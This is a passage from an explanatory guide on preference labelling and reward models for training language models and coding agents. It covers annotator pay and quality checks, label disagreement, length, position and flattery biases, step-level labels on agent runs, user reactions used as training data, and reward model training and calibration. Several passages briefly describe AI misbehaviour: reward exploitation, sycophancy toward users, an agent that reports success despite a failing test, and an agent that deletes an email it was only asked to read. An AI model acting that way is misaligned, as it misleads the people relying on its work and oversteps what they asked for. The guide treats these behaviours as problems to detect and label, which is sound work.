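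As the number of checks n grows, the company's loss from being unable to observe annotators' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. The result assumes that annotators dislike risk and respond to pay as the model predicts, and the supporting evidence comes from simulations. According to the second paper, a pass mark gives the company more control over minimum standards. A fair base rate, a modest supplement for each passed check and a minimum pass rate would combine the two approaches.

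A weekly batch can carry all of these checks together.

| Check | How to run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Mix in disguised pairs with certain answers, and replace them regularly | Poor judgement on close pairs |
| Repeated items | Show some pairs again in a later session | Any bias the annotator applies consistently |
| Swapped order | Reverse the two responses in each repeat | Biases unrelated to position |
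| Time per item | Compare with the time needed to read the material or run the code | Slow but careless work |
| Adjudication | Have a senior annotator settle disagreements and note which guideline decided them | Errors that both annotators share |
| Calibration set | Have everyone label the same small set each month | Problems that appear between rounds |

The calibration set is meant to detect annotator drift, a gradual change in how people label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and regular audits to address it. Adjudication is most useful when it leads to a clearer guideline. More votes alone may resolve little disagreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the students' comparisons and separate ratings, the pairs with the strongest disagreement still had no clear winner.

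### Annotators who paste in AI output

Gold questions do little to catch an annotator who passes the work to a chatbot, because a good chatbot will also get the obvious pairs right. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowdworkers who write free-text answers. Of the 100 who had run such studies, 44 had seen answers they attributed to AI. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed it.

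Among those 44, 64% had noticed an AI-like writing style and the same share had noticed suspiciously fast work. About a third had received very similar answers from different workers, and about a third had found leftover formatting marks. Only five had used detection software, which is unreliable. Nine had workers who said they had used AI.

Common precautions included warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste, but workers can get around all of them. After finding suspected AI text, 57% of the researchers excluded it and 39% rejected the worker's submission. Rejecting work because of its style risks punishing honest people who write fluently. Very fast completion is a better reason to exclude an answer, since it indicates low effort whether or not the worker used AI.

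These signs can help check the written reasons that accompany preference labels, but not the labels themselves, which are clicks with no writing style to examine. Agreement statistics don't help much either, because a worker who copied every answer from a chatbot could agree with other workers about as often as they agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on tasks from 14 published studies. In the seven where people agreed most, human coders averaged 0.61 with each other on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with people.

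*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works on labels given as clicks. The company has a language model label the same items, then checks whether annotators agree with each other more than the model's labels can explain. Two engineers who read the code will tend to disagree with the model on the same pairs, while a worker who copies the model won't share those disagreements. The method probably works less well when workers use a chatbot that answers differently from the company's model.

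### Noise, real difference or no preference at all

Once a team has dealt with careless and automated work, it still has to decide what the remaining disagreement means. One option is to treat it as noise. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements, weighted kappa, an agreement measure that accounts for the size of each disagreement, rose from 0.43 to 0.72. But removing such pairs is bound to raise agreement, so the increase does not show that the discarded labels were wrong.

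Others want to keep the disagreement because it reflects real differences between people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how a pipeline combines labels determines which acceptable interpretations the model learns about. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. These patterns are systematic, but personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

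The two approaches can be combined. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes removing labels that contradict the recorded preference while keeping differences of degree, such as whether the losing response is "normal" or "bad". Cases where annotators choose opposite responses are harder to resolve. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that, with three annotators, a 2–1 split could reflect a minority view or one person's misreading.

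Ghafouri and colleagues object that both sides assume annotators have preferences in the first place. They cite sixty years of survey research showing that people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real preference. Almost all of those 25 were greetings, thanks or simple factual questions. The analysis covered only cases with inconsistent scores, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

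They report that filtering inconsistent annotators out of the *PluriHarms* ratings reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. This would mean that unreliable labels tend to make a model more permissive.

The result is weaker than it looks because nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. But they had deliberately written prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from dangerous ones would therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who gave every prompt about self-harm the same high score would count as consistent. That could explain why the "consistent" half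 gave higher ratings.

The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two tests. The paper's appendix reports that 17 of 150 verdicts (11%) changed when the researchers sampled only consistent annotators, and another 11 changed when they sampled only inconsistent ones. Together these make 28, or just under 19%. Nearly two-thirds of the prompts were meant to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in the average can reverse a verdict. Splitting the annotators in half at random would show how many verdicts reverse even when annotators aren't selected by consistency.

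The best reply to the broader argument is that a reward model does not need every label to express a settled opinion. If someone would choose A 75% of the time, the standard formula turns that into a modest score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Random answers, like forced ties, leave almost no gap, so they waste money without teaching the model anything false. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the first part of this reply for weak preferences, but answer that the inconsistency they found leans in a particular direction. Their evidence for that comes from the doubtful measure, but the concern is sound, as the earlier example of breaking ties by length shows.

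A team can test much of this on its own data by comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If each also repeats their own choice only 70% of the time when shown a pair again, their own inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement. If each repeats their choice 95% of the time, they differ consistently, and averaging their labels would hide the difference. They may hold different values or read "helpful" differently, and the team has to ask them which, because a clearer guideline would fix only the difference in reading.

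### Length, position and flattery

Habits that annotators share do not show up as disagreement, so a team has to look for each one separately. For length, the simplest measure is how often the longer response wins, but longer responses are sometimes better. To separate length from quality, a team can show annotators the same code repair with two explanations, one of them padded with repetition. If annotators prefer the padded version in 65 of 100 such pairs, they are favoring length itself. On ordinary data, a team can estimate how the chance of winning changes with length among equally correct responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends controlling for length in evaluations and collecting separate labels for style.

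Position bias is easier to measure, because a team can show annotators the same pair in both orders. Suppose annotators see 200 pairs this way and change their answer on 40, choosing the left-hand response both times in 30 pairs and the right-hand one both times in 10. They favour the left, since unbiased annotators would split the 40 about evenly. Counting how often each side wins is less reliable. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, response A won 43% of the time and response B 37%, but the A responses also scored slightly higher when students rated each response alone, so the imbalance probably reflected quality. Left and right biases in different annotators can also cancel out in the overall count, so the team should test each annotator separately.

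Flattery bias is a preference for responses that agree with the user or praise them. To measure it, a team can write two versions of the same prompt, one neutral and one in which the user states a mistaken belief, and have different annotators compare the same two responses under each. For the login bug, the user in the second version might blame the session code when the fault is in the password check. One response accepts the diagnosis and edits the wrong file, while the other corrects the user and fixes the bug. If 10% of annotators choose the agreeable response after the neutral report and 30% do so after the mistaken one, the user's opinion has raised the share of labels favouring the failed repair by 20 percentage points. The team can also have annotators run both repairs before choosing, to measure how much of that shift remains once they can see which one works.

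## Labelling what agents do over many steps

An annotator can run two repairs side by side to see which one works, but this doesn't show how each agent arrived at its repair. A rollout on the login bug might take 30 steps, and one label can cover the finished code, the whole run or a single command. What the label covers determines how much the annotator has to read and how training can use the label.

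| Unit | What the annotator needs to see | Cost | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | The task and the repaired application | Lowest, and a test can often do it | One reward for the whole rollout |
| Whole trajectory | Every action, tool result and piece of reasoning | Up to an hour of staff time per run, if several people check it | A reward that excludes guesses and shortcuts; examples for training a judge |
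| Pair of trajectories | Two full runs from the same starting point | About twice that of reading one run | Reward-model training or DPO |
| Single step | The step, what the agent knew then, and what followed | Grows with the length of the run | Rewards or loss weights for individual steps |
| First decisive error | A whole failed run, the correct solution and often the live environment | Highest per label | Restarting the agent just before the error, so that it can learn a better continuation |

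Suppose at step 6 the agent reads the code for the login form and concludes that nothing else checks passwords. It edits the form at step 9. At step 15 a test of the password-reset route fails, and the agent spends the next dozen steps adjusting the form before it reports success. The final result is a failure because an empty password still works through the reset route. Someone who reads the whole trajectory can add that the agent ignored a failing test. Step labels would mark the edit at step 9 as incomplete and the later edits as wasted effort, but the decisive error is the conclusion at step 6. An engineer might still prefer this run to another failed run whose repair also locks out users with valid passwords.

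Labels on final results also hide poor work in successful runs. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divided a trivia question between two workers and ended with the right name. The workers spent eight search cycles on irrelevant actors, and one confirmed that the man was an actor just after reasoning that he was a software engineer. A single reward for the correct answer would reinforce both the irrelevant searches and the contradiction.

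### Whole runs: the OSReward procedure

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, describe a careful procedure for labelling whole trajectories. They wanted to test how well models judge runs by computer-use agents, which work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so they needed trustworthy verdicts on those runs. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and people who had not written them removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800. Agents built on four families of models then attempted the remaining tasks.

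An automatic filter removed runs that the environment had spoiled, for example because a website blocked the agent or the machine froze. Without this step, annotators would record failures the agent did not cause, and training would penalise whatever the agent was doing at the time. The filter left 1,128 runs.

A filter can also remove too much. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, dropped the 1,425 of its 7,936 runs that timed out. But some agents run out of time through their own mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes 12.7% of the failures it studied to agents using up their allowance of actions. In another of its cases, an agent waited 96 times for a command that it had never managed to enter. A training team should therefore find out why a run stopped before discarding it.

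The OSReward annotators were six computer-science graduate students who had first used the environments themselves. Three of them labelled each run independently. They read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, and wrote down the reasons for their verdict. All three agreed on 75% of runs. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and settled the verdict by discussion instead of a vote. Discarding 109 runs with remaining quality problems left 1,019, of which 440 were successes and 579 failures.

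All of this took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run kept. At $40 an hour, each reliable verdict would cost about $31. When reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for a set of especially hard cases, they still found 18 with the wrong verdict.

The annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs, which means that pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. With two possible verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha could then be at most about 0.67. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797, which must include an adjustment they do not explain beside the figure. The 83.3% is therefore the better figure for anyone comparing their own annotators with these.

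A run fails if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even if the answer is correct. For example, an agent asked for today's price of a product might remember an old price that is still correct. Rewarding that answer would teach the policy to skip the lookup, and the policy would then give wrong answers when prices changed. In the login example, if the user asks whether the reset route is also safe, an agent that says yes without opening or testing that code fails, even if the route is safe.

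The rule requires annotators to trace each claimed fact to a screen or a tool result, which is one reason they have to read the whole run. It also combines two judgements in one label, whether the answer was right and whether the agent had checked it. A team that records these separately can apply the strict rule in training and still count correct answers in its evaluations.

Sun and colleagues instructed model judges to count a run as successful despite mistakes, retries and loops, as long as the agent finally completes the task. Human annotators rated successful runs separately for efficiency and for *alignment*, meaning whether the agent's actions stayed within what the user wanted. An agent that deletes an email it was only asked to read gets zero for alignment even if it completes the task. The one successful run that scored zero raised a safety concern, so the team removed it from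 the alignment ratings. Such a run would be among the most valuable to keep in a training set, with a low reward, because labelling only the result would mark it as a success.

### Finding the decisive error

For failed runs, Li and colleagues trace the error backwards. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the fault, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator stops when the preceding steps contain no error or when the cause lies outside the agent's decisions. In the login example, the annotator traces the failed reset test to the edit at step 9, which covered only the form, and then to the mistaken conclusion at step 6.

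Labelling a run takes more than a log, so annotators also had the task description, the correct solution and access to the environment, where they could check doubtful cases. Each annotator labelled all 15 runs on a task, so they had to understand the task only once. The guidelines also set rules for common borderline cases. Annotators marked a partly correct patch as incorrect and noted their doubt, and they counted a failed installation against the agent only if it had chosen an avoidable route.

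Tracing backwards matters because the first visible problem often appears long after the mistake. Annotators who read forward and stop at the first error message would usually mark a symptom rather than its cause. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble in 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. These occurred at median steps of about 7, 12 and 16, respectively. In the longer computer tasks that Hu and colleagues studied, high-level mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the final step.

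They also need a precise definition of the error they are looking for. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which the task was still solvable, so an early slip that the agent later corrects does not count. This definition also lets a team test a label by restoring the environment to the state just before the marked step and checking whether an agent can still finish from there.

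In the same study, Hu and colleagues tested how much such a label helps by putting agents back into 2,250 states reached after their own mistakes. Without help, the agents completed 4.5% of the tasks. A warning that an earlier step contained an error raised this to 6.4%, and naming the step, the application and the type of error raised it to 10.0%. Nine runs in ten still failed even with those details, so a label that identifies the error is a poor substitute for an example of the correction.

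Corrections can come from automatic checks. To train an agent to recover, the same team built artificial tasks with known answers and had models continue from faulty states, giving them hints where necessary. They kept the continuations that passed the checks and removed the hints from the training data. One epoch of training on 8,577 of these recoveries raised a 35-billion-parameter model's recovery rate by about 10 percentage points, while more training on clean successes left it unchanged at 0.35%. The project used human labels to find where agents failed and to supply the test, and software to produce the training data.

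### Agreement on steps and on results

Li and colleagues had two people independently label a random 15% of their runs and report a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step. If each annotator marks one step in a 40-step run, this means they choose the same step about 74% of the time. The annotators were co-authors of the study who had discussed the scheme at length, so newly hired staff would probably agree less.

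Agreement on whether a run completed its task was somewhat higher. Hu and colleagues had second annotators label 30% of the runs by three agents and found kappas between 0.77 and 0.88, with raw agreement between 89% and 99%. Higher agreement is expected here, since annotators choose between two answers for completion but among dozens for the critical step. However, the studies also used different tasks and annotators. Hu and colleagues give no agreement figure for the root-cause step, which their most detailed hint names. If some root-cause labels were wrong, the hint sometimes directed agents to the wrong step, and a correct one would have helped more than the results suggest.

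A kappa for the exact step also treats every disagreement as equally bad. Two engineers who mark steps 6 and 7 of the login run have found much the same mistake, and restarting the agent before either step would give it a fair chance of succeeding. If they mark steps 6 and 15, one of them has labelled a symptom of the mistake. It is worth reporting the distance between the two marks alongside kappa and sending only widely separated pairs to a reviewer.

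Labels for the type of step raise a similar question of how detailed to be. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, by Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), proposes a shared vocabulary of 10 broad actions, such as planning and retrieval, divided into 46 narrower ones. Agreement between two of the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.87 on the broad actions and 0.72 on the narrower ones. The test used only 20 sentences, all from published descriptions of agents, so it gives little evidence of how well people would agree on real logs. The project's library of ambiguous cases, each with an agreed label and the rule behind it, is easier to reuse. An annotation team can build a similar library from its own disagreements.

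### Tools for labelling steps

Ordinary annotation software, such as Label Studio or doccano, lets people label a document or mark passages in it, but does not represent tool calls or handoffs between agents. Monitoring platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse record and display these events, but were not built for structured labelling. Huang and colleagues observe that researchers studying agent failures therefore tend to build their own tools and then discard them.

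The annotation tool Annotrace reads six log formats and converts each run into an ordered list of nested steps. If a worker agent's reply contains three rounds of searching, the annotator labels each round and the software leaves the enclosing reply unselected, so nobody labels the same work twice. The team writes its own questions and can make one depend on the answer to another. For example, "What went wrong?" might appear only after the annotator has marked a step as incorrect. If the team renames a label halfway through the project, the tool keeps the old answers and flags them.

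Annotrace can also use a language model to suggest questions after reading ten sample runs, and then to answer those questions for each run before the annotator does. Annotrace records whether a person or a model gave each answer, and a model's suggestion never replaces a human decision.

The evidence for the tool is thin so far. It divided 40 runs into the same 235 units that an earlier project had marked by hand, which shows that it can read that format correctly. Its reported kappa of 0.82 comes from two models answering 22 questions, with no people involved. Huang and colleagues did not test whether annotators work faster or more accurately with it. A team choosing a tool can still use its features as a checklist and add one requirement from OSReward, whose labelling website required annotators to explain their verdicts in writing.

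### Labels that a model drafts and people check

Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,794 runs containing more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited its evidence. Two people then independently read the complete run, checked the evidence and decided every label. Their agreement on the key labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

These figures are higher than the 0.73 in *CodeTracer*, but both people had started from the same draft. In the experiment with 410 annotators described earlier, a model's suggestions pulled people's labels towards its own. This effect, called *anchoring*, can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two engineers working alone would pick the same step in 70% of runs, and each would match the model's choice equally often. If each independently accepts the model's draft without thought in 70%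 of runs, both accept it in 49% of runs and always agree there. In the other 51%, they still agree 70% of the time, so their overall agreement rises from 70% to about 85%.

Zhao and colleagues required annotators to review the full run, which should limit the effect, but they did not measure it. A team can measure it by withholding the draft for a random tenth of runs and comparing the labels. It can also put deliberate mistakes in some drafts, for example by moving the decisive error from step 6 to step 15, and count how often annotators correct them. If annotators leave most of these mistakes uncorrected, they are approving the model's labels without checking them.

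Drafts are safest where people can check them quickly. An annotator can confirm "The agent never ran the reset test" with one search of the log. Confirming "Step 6 caused the failure" takes nearly as much reading as working it out from scratch, and the draft is more likely to be wrong. The 2025 models that Li and colleagues tested reached an F1 score of at most 48% when locating the steps behind a failure. For such judgements, annotators should record their own answer before seeing the draft, and the team should keep both.

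### Users as annotators

People who use an agent at work already judge what it does, and their replies cost nothing to collect. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turned 125,528 conversations between a company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant into training data. A *round* is one user message and the assistant's full response to it, and the user's next message is evidence of whether they were satisfied. About three-quarters of the later messages were neutral, and complaints outnumbered approval by nearly six to one (see the opening section).

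A language model assigned these labels under detailed rules. It had to quote the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It recorded what the user expressed separately from whether the user was fair. If an engineer says "looks fine" about a recursive function that never stops, the label is positive but unfair, and the exchange can't be used as a good example under the rules. If the engineer blames the assistant for failing to read a file that another program has locked, the label is negative and unfair.

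Many of the rules deal with context. An error message that the user pastes after running the assistant's code counts as a complaint, but it is neutral if the assistant had asked to see it. "Did you forget to add the index?" counts as a complaint, even though it is a question. "Okay" is positive if the user goes on to use the result, and neutral if it stands alone or introduces a new task.

The data also included reasons for the complaints. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of them, misunderstanding for 21.1%, and unrequested work, such as overwriting a file, for 6.3%. A test of the requested feature would probably miss unrequested work. The data also contained 9,253 cases in which a user rejected one response and accepted a corrected version, which can serve as preference pairs.

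There are many labels, but their quality is less certain. The study reports that 98.9% of users' evaluations were reasonable, but this figure comes from the same model that assigned the labels. It also reports that users complained in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones. The labelling model also decided which conversations had failed, after reading the same complaints, so complaints and failures were bound to be correlated. Having engineers label a few hundred rounds would be a much stronger check.

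### Training on users' reactions

The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on these reactions because it expected a stronger policy to learn to exploit the reward model's simplified representation of what users want. Instead, the team trained the policy directly on the conversations in three ways. The baseline imitated every response equally. A second version gave responses that users liked a weight of 1.2 and those they disliked a weight of 0.8.

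The third, Span-KTO, pushes the policy away from disliked responses. It scores each response S by how much more likely the policy makes it than a fixed reference model does:

r(S) = Σ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

where x is the context, the yₜ are the response's tokens, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. It compares r(S) with z, a running average over recent responses. With σ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

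- −σ(β(r(S) − z)) for a response the user liked, which training lowers by making the response more likely;
- −σ(−β(r(S) − z)) for one the user disliked, which training lowers by making it less likely.

The constant β sets how strongly each reaction counts. Neutral responses are used for ordinary imitation training. Unlike DPO, the method does not need two responses to the same request, so it suits conversations where most complaints have no accepted correction to pair with them.

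On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the baseline solved 54.2% of tasks and Span-KTO solved 59.8%. On the company's internal benchmark, the rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Reweighting helped less, and with the wrong weight it could do worse than plain imitation. Plain imitation averaged 41.8% over three benchmarks. Giving disliked responses a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving those responses out lowered it to 37.2%. A response that annoys the user may still contain twenty sound steps and only one bad one, and discarding the response discards the sound steps too.

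The comparison used the best checkpoint from each method, and the team tuned β on some of the same benchmarks, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The comparison also didn't include a version trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the improvement came from the users' reactions rather than the change of method. Coding benchmarks also can't detect whether the policy learned to please users at the expense of good work, a known risk of training on approval.

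### Why silence is hard to interpret

When an engineer asks for a login form and then writes "Add a 'remember me' feature", the second message counts as neutral under the rules, because it doesn't show whether the engineer has tried the form or whether the form works.

The overall percentages don't show how many silent users received bad work. Suppose users complain only about bad responses and praise only good ones, and 20% of responses draw complaints. If users complain about nine in ten bad responses, about 22% of all responses were bad, but only 3% of those in the neutral group were. If they complain about half, 40% of all responses were bad, including 26% of the neutral group. Both cases produce the same counts of praise, complaints and silence. Span-KTO imitates neutral responses, so in the second case about a quarter of the neutral responses it imitates would be bad.

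Users are also more likely to stay silent about some faults than others. An engineer will notice a page that crashes, but may not notice that the password-reset route still accepts an empty password. The agent in the login example could report success, receive "okay, next task", and leave in place a fault that an attacker could find. The last response in a conversation also has no reply after it, even though it often contains the version of the code that the user kept. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds.

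A team can estimate how often code in its own product is faulty when the user doesn't complain by having engineers run the code from a random sample of neutral and final responses. If 30 of 300 are faulty, the rate is 10%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. The team can also check whether the user kept the change, reverted it or reported the same bug a week later.

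## Training a reward model and deciding whether to use it

A training run produces far more rollouts than people can label, so a reward model has to score the rest. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with one small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score.

### From a preference to a loss

The formula given earlier for the chance that one response beats another comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons published in 1952. It gives every response i a strength pᵢ greater than zero and assumes that a person prefers response i to response j with probability

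P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Strengths have to be positive, so it is easier to work with scores that can take any value. Writing pᵢ = e^(rᵢ) and dividing top and bottom by e^(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The chance of preferring one response is therefore a logistic function, σ, of the difference between the two scores. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. The probability of a whole set of labels is the product of the individual probabilities, and maximising that product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms. Each pair therefore adds

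loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives 1.8 to a repair that closes every route to an empty password and 0.6 to one that fixes only the login form. The gap of 1.2 corresponds to a predicted 77% chance that an engineer prefers the first. If the label agrees, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. If someone flipped the label by mistake, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46. Training on the correct label widens the gap, and training on the flipped one narrows it, but the slope of the loss is 0.23 in size for the correct label and 0.77 for the flipped one. One mislabelled pair therefore cancels the effect of about three correct ones.

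The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so scores of 1.8 for a login bug repair and 0.6 for a database bug repair don't show which repair is better.

### Training steps

The team first sets aside test data, splitting by prompt instead of by pair. If the 36 pairs from nine ranked responses fall on both sides of the split, the test responses will also appear in the training data. For coding agents, splitting by repository is safer because two bugs in one repository share code and conventions.

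Near-identical prompts cause the same leak, so the team removes near-duplicates before splitting the data. Malik and colleagues also compared the prompts for their benchmark with twenty widely used evaluations to make sure none overlapped. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, describes another simple check. Its developers dropped missing, empty and otherwise degenerate responses, then compared the average length of chosen and rejected responses in each dataset, and their average scores from an existing reward model. A large difference in length means the new model may learn to reward length.

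Pairs made from one ranking share many of the same responses, and Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling them through the dataset made the reward model overfit. The remedy, as Lambert describes it, is to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it yields 36 pairs instead of 6.

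If annotators could record ties, the team can train on a tie by averaging the losses for the two possible labels. That average is smallest when the two scores are equal. For strength of preference, Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin m inside the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

When the score gap is 1.2, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.60, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Adding a margin also means that the score gap no longer translates directly into a probability.

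Reward models are usually trained for one pass over the data, since a second may lead the model to memorise it. Malik and colleagues found that one pass isn't always best. Eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had made two passes, and several models with more than one pass also did well in reinforcement learning. A team can choose the number of passes by measuring the loss on held-out prompts after each pass and stopping when it rises.

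Finally, the team puts the scores on a fixed scale, for example by scoring a set of responses from the starting policy, then subtracting the mean of those scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect algorithms that compare rollouts only with others on the same task. Dividing matters when the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because halving the scores doubles the penalty's relative weight.

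### Kinds of reward model

| Type | What it returns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One number per response | Fast and cheap to run | No sign of what the score rests on |
| Outcome | At each token, the chance that the answer will prove correct | Learns from passes and failures, without pairs | Blind to bad reasoning that ends well |
| Process | A score at the end of each step | Locates the mistake | Needs labels on steps |
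| Generative | Written reasons, then a verdict | People can check the reasons | Slower, and the reasons may be unsound |
| Rubric judge | A mark for each item | The team can see and edit the criteria | Misses any fault that nobody listed |
| Ensemble | The combined verdict of several models | Disagreement flags doubtful cases | Higher cost; shared errors remain |

Small scalar models have performed well compared with large general-purpose judges. In results Malik and colleagues published in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork led their benchmark with 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5% overall but did much better than the Skywork model on mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%). A team with several kinds of task may therefore want a different grader for each.

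A larger reward model can still help within one model family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of several sizes by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, led to the best style-adjusted scores on Arena Hard. The 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making the policy's answers longer. On code, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

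A generative reward model can pick the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer over the clinical one, but the reason it generates is that bullet points make the sympathetic answer easier to scan. A policy trained on such judgments may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

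To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference reason for each pair and checked whether the reward model's reason matched it. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, 59% of the correct verdicts from one specialised judge, RRM-32B, rested on a mismatched reason. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on that data from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the team rewarded the judge only if both verdict and reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and mismatches fell to 29.2%. A pair may have more than one good reason, which complicates the check. The written reasons that NVIDIA bought along with its labels help here, because Gemini could combine several people's explanations instead of inventing its own.

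Judges that compare two responses do not directly produce a reward for each one. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a tournament in which the judge compares responses in pairs and a response drops out after two losses. With K responses, the one that finishes in place ρ earns

1 − (ρ − 1)/(K − 1),

so four rollouts earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Rank hides absolute quality, and the best of four failed repairs would also earn 1. An agent team could use a test to remove failures before holding the tournament.

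Ensembles help less than expected when their members make the same mistakes. OSReward, a study of judges for computer-use agents, found that a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

### Accuracy and calibration on held-out labels

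The first acceptance test is how often the reward model picks the response that people preferred. Errors in the test labels limit this figure. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model agrees with only 85% of them. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators', a model with true accuracy a agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.70a.

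A measured 75% therefore implies a true accuracy of 0.60/0.70, or about 86%. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed label error rate. It would be 81% with 10% label errors and 92% with 20%. The correction also increases sampling error, which on 500 test pairs rises from about 3.8 points either way to 5.4.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the annotators' errors and the reward model's errors are independent. If annotators tend to choose long, confident answers and the reward model has learned to do the same, their errors coincide, and even the uncorrected figure may overstate the model's accuracy. A few hundred pairs for which senior engineers have run the code and determined the better answer are more useful here than several thousand ordinary labels.

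Calibration tests whether the win probabilities the formula gives for score gaps match actual win rates. The team groups test pairs by predicted probability and counts how often the response the model favoured won. If that response wins only 78% of the time in the group where the model predicts 90%, the model is overconfident. If other groups show the same pattern, dividing every score by about 1.7 corrects it without changing any ranking. With 15% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 85% of its comparisons on average. A score gap of about 1.7 corresponds to 85%, so much larger gaps imply more certainty than the labels can support.

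The ties part of RewardBench 2 comes close to a calibration test. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues require the gap in reward between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the right ones. Otherwise the policy could gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting a mistake.

Judges that give graded ratings need the same check. Sun and colleagues had judges rate the successful runs for efficiency and alignment, as the annotators had done. The judges ranked runs better than they assigned rating levels, and they gave nearly every run the top mark for alignment. Using such ratings as a reward would hardly penalise an agent that finished the task but did something unwanted on the way.

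### Edits that change one thing

Held-out accuracy doesn't show which features the reward model relies on. To find out, a team can take a response, change one feature and score both versions. *RM-Bench* (2024) is a public benchmark that tests reward models on subtle changes in content and differences in style.

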